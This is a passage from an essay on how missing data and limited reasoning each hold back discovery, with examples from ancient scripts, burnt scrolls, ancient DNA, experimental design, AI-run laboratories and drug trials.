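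In June 2026, AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* reported that Tom Di Mino, an AI engineer and amateur linguist, believed he had read Linear A as an extinct Semitic language. The blog's author, who knows Di Mino, said that experts at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing the claim. If Di Mino is right, scholars already had enough text to decipher the script. The best test would be whether his solution makes sense of inscriptions he didn't use to work it out, as Ventris's did.

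The Phaistos Disc is a fired clay disc about 16 cm across, made between about 1850 and 1700 BC and stamped with 45 different signs. Suppose that each sign stands for a different one of 60 syllables in a language we know. The key would then have an entropy of 232 bits. If the language's patterns supplied 2 bits per sign (an invented but reasonable figure), the unicity distance would be 116 signs, and the disc's text would be long enough to decipher.

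But we don't know the language, so its vocabulary and grammar are part of the key as well. With only 241 signs, people can make many languages fit, and they have published many incompatible readings.

Better analysis can still extract some information from the disc. *The Phaistos Disk* (Davis, 2018) compares how signs combine within words on the disc and in Linear A. Signs that look alike in the two scripts also combine in similar ways, more than chance would explain, which suggests that both scripts record the same language. A later study by Davis, which Altuntaş (2026) describes on the archaeology news site Arkeonews, gave every sign on the disc an experimental sound. With these sounds, 108 of the disc's 115 distinct pairs of neighboring signs also occur in Linear A. Davis chose the sounds to make this number as high as possible, so the result shows only that the disc could be in the language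 of Linear A, and he does not present it as a decipherment. To read the disc, we would probably need more texts in the same script or an understanding of Linear A.

### Burnt scrolls

When Vesuvius erupted in AD 79, it buried a library at Herculaneum and turned the papyrus scrolls to charcoal. Excavators found them in the 1750s, and many fell apart when people tried to unroll them. X-rays can show the layers inside a closed scroll, but the ink and the burnt papyrus are both mostly carbon, so the writing is almost invisible in the scans.

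In 2019 a team led by the computer scientist Brent Seales scanned two of the scrolls in great detail at a particle accelerator. Four years later, a public contest called the Vesuvius Challenge gave the scans to anyone who wanted to try reading them. One contestant, Casey Handmer, stared at the images until he noticed a faint texture, like cracked mud, where there was ink. A student named Luke Farritor trained a neural network to find more of this texture, and the first word he could read was the Greek for "purple".

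By early 2024 Farritor, Youssef Nader and Julian Schilliger had recovered more than 2,000 letters from one scroll, about 5% of its text, including a discussion of whether scarce things give more pleasure than plentiful ones. In 2025 researchers read the title of another unopened scroll, *On Vices*, by the philosopher Philodemus.

For more than 250 years the limit was missing data, because nobody could measure the ink without destroying the scroll. After Seales made the scans, the limit was cognitive, and nobody noticed the crackle for about four years. The networks also had to avoid inventing characters, as software that sharpens license plates can. They classified patches smaller than a letter, so they couldn't fill in the missing letters of a Greek word.

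### How long DNA lasts

DNA is unusual because scientists have measured how quickly it disappears. In 2012 Morten Allentoft and colleagues published a study of 158 bones of the moa, a giant extinct bird from New Zealand. They found that at an average temperature of about 13 °C, half of all DNA stretches 242 letters long had broken after 521 years. Shorter stretches last proportionally longer because they have fewer places to break, so half of all 30-letter stretches would survive for 4,200 years.

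After 50,000 years at that temperature, about one in 4,000 stretches of 30 letters would still be whole, but only about one in 10²⁹ stretches of 242 letters. Early methods of reading DNA depended mainly on longer pieces. Newer machines read huge numbers of short ones, and computers work out where each belongs by comparing it with the genome of a living relative. Researchers used this approach to produce a draft of the Neanderthal genome, which they published in 2010, some 40,000 years after the last Neanderthals died.

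Cold slows the decay of DNA. In 2022 a team reported finding DNA about two million years old in frozen soil in northern Greenland. It showed that mastodons had once lived there among trees. Other molecules have also lasted longer than most scientists expected. In 2025 researchers described RNA, which is much more fragile than DNA, from a mammoth that died about 40,000 years ago, and proteins from a rhinoceros tooth more than 20 million years old.

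People have also mistakenly believed that a trace survived. In 1994 a team announced that it had DNA from a bone about 80 million years old, probably a dinosaur's, but the DNA turned out to be human contamination. Allentoft and colleagues estimated that even at −5 °C every link in a DNA strand would be broken after about 7 million years. I would bet against anyone recovering a dinosaur's genome from its bones, with much more confidence than Turner could have had about colors, because chemists have measured how DNA decays, whereas people kept believing that pigment could not survive mainly because few had looked for it.

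Even when a trace is gone, we may be able to answer a rougher version of the question from other evidence. As Turner says, fossils don't record how many tyrannosaurs were alive at one time. But in 2021 Charles Marshall and colleagues used the area where tyrannosaurs lived and the population densities of large animals today to estimate that there were about 20,000, with a plausible range from 1,300 to 328,000.

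## Agents that choose what to observe

People who study tyrannosaurs can't go back and count them, so they have to work with the traces that survive. But an agent studying something in the present can often choose what to observe next, or change something and see what happens. Greater intelligence reduces only cognitive limits when the data is fixed, but an agent that can act may also use its intelligence to get better data and so reduce the informational limit.

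The detective with 1,048,576 equally likely suspects, or 20 bits of uncertainty, can now ask yes-or-no questions and always gets true answers. Asking about one suspect at a time takes about 524,000 questions on average. If every question splits the remaining suspects in half, 20 questions are enough.

Asking "Was it this person?" yields only about 0.00002 bits on average, because the answer is almost certainly no. Asking about a trait that half the suspects share yields 1 bit, about 49,000 times as much. Asking "Is the culprit left-handed?" yields 0.469 bits, since about a tenth of the suspects are left-handed.

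No yes-or-no answer can supply more than 1 bit on average, so even an unbounded reasoner would need 20 questions. If 10% of the answers are wrong, each supplies at most 0.531 bits, and the detective needs at least about 38 questions. A detective who chooses well needs far fewer observations, but only because useful questions are available. A well-made safe with a million combinations gives no sign that a guess was close or that its first digit was right, so even the cleverest thief has to try the combinations one by one.

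### The value of an experiment

The *expected information gain* of an experiment is the average amount by which its result will reduce the agent's uncertainty about a question Q:

expected information gain = H(Q) − average of H(Q | result)

The agent averages the gain over the results it might get, weighted by how probable it thinks each one is. This expected gain is the mutual information between the question and the result. Opening an urn in Laplace's example has an expected gain of 0.918 bits. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956 that experimenters should choose the design with the largest expected gain, as *Optimal experimental design* (2024) recounts.

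*Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) explains how to do this one step at a time. The agent runs the best experiment, updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, and calculates the gains again before choosing the next. This usually works better than fixing all the experiments in advance. But calculating the gains can take a great deal of computing, because the agent has to work out what it would believe after every possible result. With one common method, making the estimate ten times more accurate takes about a thousand times as much computing. Newer methods need less, but limited computing can still restrict how well the agent chooses what to observe.

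The most informative experiment may cost too much or be dangerous. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) gives a rule for choosing experiments in automated laboratories. The rule adds the expected usefulness of the result to the information gained, then subtracts the cost and the risk, each with its own weight.

Expected information gain takes into account only the hypotheses that the agent has thought of. Luis and Walter Alvarez measured iridium only to learn how long a layer of clay had taken to form, so if they had estimated the measurement's value beforehand, they would probably not have included what it revealed about a meteorite. Rainforth and colleagues accept that the method depends on how well the agent's model fits the world, and say that rules of thumb can work better when nobody can build an accurate model.

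### Watching and intervening

The needle of a barometer and the pressure of the air rise and fall together. Someone who had only a record of both, and didn't know what a barometer was, might not be able to tell which drives the other. Suppose two quantities X and Y each follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Two hypotheses fit:

X causes Y: Y = 0.8X + noise

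Y causes X: X = 0.8Y + noise

Under both hypotheses, the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6. They predict exactly the same distribution of points, so they are observationally equivalent, and even a trillion observations would not change the prior odds between them.

If you force X to be 10 and X causes Y, then Y will be about 8, give or take 0.6. If Y causes X instead, forcing X does nothing to Y, which stays around 0, give or take 1. You can therefore conclude that X causes Y if Y is above 5, and that Y causes X if it is lower. Either way, the chance of a mistake is about one in 3.5 million. Similarly, if you pushed the barometer's needle, the air pressure would stay the same.

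This assumes that the rule still holds when X is as large as 10. If you can only change X a little, you may have to repeat the experiment many times. The method also assumes that nothing else causes both X and Y. If something does, forcing X doesn't change Y, which is also what would happen if Y caused X. To tell these cases apart, you would need to force Y as well.

An agent can sometimes find the direction of causation without intervening. In 2006, Shohei Shimizu and colleagues showed that the direction can generally be inferred from the data if the noise does not follow a bell curve. Before then, people who had such data but thought they needed an experiment were held back by a cognitive limit rather than missing data.

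### Cavendish's balance

If every mass in the solar system were twice as large and gravity were half as strong, apples would fall and planets would move just as they do now. Watching them therefore can't reveal how heavy the Earth is. Isaac Newton guessed that the Earth was five or six times as dense as water, but he had no way to measure its density.

Separating the strength of gravity from the Earth's mass required measuring the pull of an object of known mass. In 1774 Nevil Maskelyne measured how far a Scottish mountain pulled a plumb line aside. The mountain's mass was difficult to estimate, and the resulting estimate of the Earth's density was about 18% too low.

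John Michell designed a better instrument but died before he could use it. Henry Cavendish rebuilt it and published his results in 1798. He hung a 1.8-meter rod from a thin wire, with a lead ball of about 0.7 kg at each end, and placed a 158 kg lead ball near each small one. The pull on each small ball was more than 50,000 times as strong as the pull between the two apples in titotal's example, but only about a fifty-millionth of the ball's weight.

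The instrument made this tiny force visible by excluding almost every other influence. The Earth's pull acts straight down, so it doesn't twist the wire. The first wire was so easy to twist that the rod took about 15 minutes to swing back and forth once, and the large balls shifted the rod's ends by about 4 mm. Cavendish shut the apparatus in a case to keep out drafts and read it through telescopes from outside the room. He also moved the large balls to the other side of the small ones, which reversed the pull. A constant error, such as one from a rod that did not hang quite straight, canceled out when he compared the two positions.

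Cavendish concluded that the Earth is 5.48 times as dense as water, within 1% of the modern figure of 5.51. A far more capable reasoner might have designed his torsion balance as soon as Newton published the law of gravitation, more than a century earlier, but it would still have had to build the balance and wait for the rod to settle.

### What slows an intelligent agent down

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, considers how much a very intelligent AI could speed up science. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, suggests thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence". An air force that is short of planes gains little from more pilots, and an AI may likewise be short of something other than intelligence. He lists five such factors:

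- The outside world has its own speed. Cells grow and animals age at a certain rate, and many experiments can't begin until earlier ones finish.
- Data may be lacking. Particle physicists have many theories and too few observations to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- People impose constraints, including laws, the rules of clinical trials and their own habits.
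- Physical laws set limits that nobody can break, such as the speed of light.

Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better with today's data, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. He expects such exceptions to matter more over time. In his view, physical laws are the only absolute limit on an AI. Other factors would hold it back at first, but it would eventually find ways around them, for example by designing new instruments or replacing animal experiments with faster tests on cells.

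His main evidence comes from biology. He thinks that roughly one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter cells, drives more than half of all progress in the field. Some of these discoveries came late. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, which is part of the bacterial immune system, but they took about 25 years to realize that it could be used to edit genes. Limited intelligence was probably not the only cause of the delay, since the first experiment showing that CRISPR protects bacteria from viruses dates from 2007.

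Amodei guesses that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He is very skeptical that it could fit 100 years into one, because researchers have to go through some cycles of experiment and redesign to learn what they can't deduce.

Economists have a model of this kind of shortage. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide production into a physical part P and an intelligence part I. One simple case of their formula is

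output = 2PI / (P + I)

With P fixed at 1, raising I from 1 to 10 raises output from 1 to 1.82. Raising I to 1,000 gives 1.998, and output stays below 2 however large I becomes. This ceiling exists because intelligence and physical work each need the other. If intelligence could replace physical work, output could keep growing. Kording and Marinescu note that technology may gradually turn physical tasks into virtual ones, which for a laboratory would mean computing an experiment's result without running it. The ceiling also assumes that P stays fixed, but Amodei expects AI to help build more and better laboratories.

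### Data that nobody has yet

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) makes the stronger claim that, for most tasks, the data an AI would need do not exist until an agent acts in the world. Reed argues that AI therefore can't become superhuman at everything by improving itself inside a datacenter, though many people expect this to happen quickly once AI can do AI research. By Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Reed expects an isolated AI to keep improving at its tests without getting much better at the tasks they are supposed to represent.

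People have written a great deal about how to negotiate or run a company, but they have left few step-by-step records of doing it. Reed compares learning from such writing to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Programming is his main exception, because the code programmers leave behind is the work itself.

Reed argues that even enormous gains in how much future AI learns from each example would achieve nothing "if the sum of relevant data is 0". The data processing inequality supports this claim, since reasoning can't add information that the data lack.

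He also doubts that an AI could simulate what is missing, drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek. Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could gather the knowledge an economy depends on, because it is scattered among millions of people and often concerns a particular time and place. Reed, who credits Ludwig von Mises with making the point first, adds that some of this knowledge doesn't exist until people act. For example, customers may not know whether they would buy a new product until they see it in a shop with a price on it.

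Reed gives the example of Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, and within minutes the other players' moves make the plan useless.

Amodei also suspects that economies are too complex for anyone to run from the center. He reports the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's counterargument that companies such as Walmart and Uber are beginning to understand consumers better than any decentralized process could. If so, a central agent can use this kind of knowledge, contrary to Hayek. But the companies got their data by dealing with millions of customers, which is what Reed says an AI would have to do.

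Reed is right that no amount of reasoning can replace an observation nobody has made, but we can't infer from this how many observations an agent needs. The detective starts with no evidence and may need 524,000 questions or 20. A much better player than Reed might also arrive with a useless plan, then work out the opponents' habits in the first hour and win.

Reed doubts that researchers in a datacenter could develop such a fast learner without a wide range of real problems to test it on. But they could test it on problems whose answers other people have already recorded. For example, they could hide the results of thousands of old experiments and reveal only those the learner asks for. This would show how well the learner chooses experiments, though not how well it deals with people who react to what it does.

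There are also usually some relevant data. Reed doubts that any AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most in its war. A company could still simulate how each design flies, because engineers know the laws of aerodynamics, but it can't reliably simulate how the enemy will respond. Simulation can replace observation to the extent that known rules determine the result, as they do in chess.

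### How many experiments has AI saved?

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) points out that AI can check a candidate solution in mathematics at almost no cost, whereas tests in biomedicine are slow, expensive and only partly informative. Choosing experiments well therefore matters more in a laboratory than in mathematics. In a *self-driving laboratory*, a program chooses each experiment and robots carry it out. The program usually relies on *Bayesian optimization*, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and picks the experiment most likely to improve on them.

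*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how many experiments such methods save. The median reduction was sixfold, for example from 60 experiments to 10, and reductions ranged from 1.3-fold to 100-fold. Most comparisons were with experiments chosen at random or on a regular grid, which are easier to beat than a good scientist's choices. In one simple task where only a temperature could be adjusted, human experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the algorithm needed 10.

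The review also describes a contest between an algorithm and 50 chemists, based on results a laboratory had already recorded. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, presumably because they could draw on their knowledge of chemistry. By the 15th experiment, the algorithm had overtaken them on average, and within 50 experiments it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. The advantage of choosing experiments well usually peaks after 10 to 20 experiments per adjustable setting. It then shrinks, because a search that covers most of the possibilities will find the best ones whatever order it tries them in.

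AI agents can do better than the standard algorithm. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, had a robot mix red, yellow and blue dye with water until the mixture absorbed light like a target sample. Claude Opus 5 chose the mixtures in half of the runs, without knowing that the task was about color:

| Target | Mixtures Claude needed | Mixtures Bayesian optimization needed |
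|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21 |
| 2 | 23 | 34 |
| 3 | 11 | No match within 48 |

Much of the difference came from the first mixtures each method tried. Bayesian optimization began with 12 random mixtures, and by then Claude had already matched two of the targets. Claude began with an equal mixture and the four pure liquids. This was a good choice because the light a dye absorbs is roughly proportional to its amount, so measuring the pure liquids provides much of the information needed to predict any mixture. Luck may explain part of the result, since each method was run only once per target.

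*La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches by having a language model set up and supervise Bayesian optimization. The system raised the yield of a chemical reaction from 30% to 59% in 23 experiments over five days. It also cost less and used much less starting material than a human-directed campaign.

But Möller and colleagues describe evidence against letting language models choose experiments alone. In a search for a catalyst with 25 adjustable settings, human experts and a language model could each run 160 experiments. On average, the experts found a more active catalyst than the model did in two attempts. The model searched a narrow range and made errors that only human inspection caught, though it needed only about 1 hour of reasoning, compared with 34.7 hours for the experts.

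In another study they describe, Gupta and colleagues shuffled the experimental results before showing them to AI agents, and the agents did about as well as they had with unshuffled results. The agents were choosing experiments based on what they had learned in training. Such an agent may pick good experiments, but it learns almost nothing from their results.

### More experiments in fewer rounds

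An agent that is short of time may prefer to run many experiments at once, even if most of them turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose the answer is a whole number from 1 to 1,048,576, and each experiment shows only whether it is above some value you choose. You can trade experiments for rounds:

| Rounds | Experiments in each round | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 |
| 4 | 31 | 124 |
| 2 | 1,023 | 2,046 |
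| 1 | 1,048,575 | 1,048,575 |

If each round takes a month, going from 20 rounds to 2 saves a year and a half but requires about 2,000 extra experiments. If you could ask about the number's binary digits instead, 20 questions in a single round would be enough, because no question depends on the answer to another.

Smith, Wong and colleagues describe a large search of this kind in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, and an automated laboratory tested 36,000 of them in six months. Most reactions took about 20 hours, so testing them one after another would have taken about 82 years. The laboratory ran many at once, and GPT-5 had only six rounds in which to learn from the results.

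The cost of the protein fell to $422 per gram, 40% below the best published figure. GPT-5 was only partly responsible, because people improved some of the ingredients along the way and gave it the paper that reported the previous record. Nobody ran the same search with human designers, so we don't know whether GPT-5 needed fewer experiments than they would have. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) calls iteration the bottleneck in much of the life sciences. The laboratory made each round much larger, but the reactions still took 20 hours.

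Speed also doesn't help if people misread the results. The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which makes new materials, now runs experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*. In 2023 its researchers published a paper reporting that the lab had made dozens of new materials within days. They later had to correct the paper after other scientists questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

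### A drug trial that takes five years

Suppose a disease kills 20% of patients within five years, and researchers want to know how many of those deaths a new drug would prevent in that time. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials is eventually approved. If each candidate has a 10% chance of working, testing 20 at once gives an 88% chance that at least one will. A far more capable agent might choose candidates that each have a 50% chance, and would then need only three for about the same chance of success. It would run 17 fewer trials and avoid giving thousands of patients a useless drug, but it would still have to wait five years for the answer.

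More effective drugs can also be tested in smaller trials. By the usual standards, researchers need about 12,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a drug that lowers deaths from 20% to 18%. If the drug lowers deaths to 10%, they need about 400. Amodei argues that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, and notes that regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. Those trials could be quick because people were catching COVID every week.

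The benefit of a strong drug may show early in a large trial. If deaths occur evenly over the five years, then after one year of a trial of 12,000 people there would be about 240 deaths in the untreated half and 120 in the treated half, a gap that chance would almost never produce. Researchers could then offer everyone the drug. But they would not know whether the benefit lasts or whether the drug damages the liver in the fourth year, even if they had followed a million people for that one year.

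An earlier marker, such as a protein in the blood that changes within six months, could save more time. Suppose a marker is right for 90% of the drugs that work and 90% of those that don't. If a candidate starts with a 10% chance of working, a good result raises that chance to 50%. If only the fourth version of a drug works, testing each version in a five-year trial takes 20 years. Four rounds with the marker and one full trial at the end take seven years.

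Relying on markers can go badly wrong, though. After a heart attack, patients with many irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that suppress irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs. In its 1991 report, 63 of the 755 patients who took them had died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. The correlation between irregular beats and death was real, but it didn't show what suppressing the beats would do. A more capable agent could search old trials for markers that had held up across many kinds of drugs, but those markers might still fail for a drug that worked in a new way.

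Simulation could in principle replace the marker. The laws governing the body's molecules are known, but nobody can run the simulation for a whole person or measure a patient in enough detail to start it. An agent might find a good enough shortcut. If it then correctly predicted the results of many finished trials it had not seen, patients might reasonably take its next drug without waiting for a five-year trial.

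Reed's claim holds for the drug's actual effects in the fifth year, which nobody can observe until someone has taken it for that long. An agent could still predict those effects, or cut several five-year waits to one, as Amodei expects. For treatments against aging, even one wait could be very long. Amodei thinks AI might double the human lifespan within 5 to 10 years of becoming powerful enough, but he adds in a footnote that we might not know by then, because the people in the studies would not have had time to grow old.
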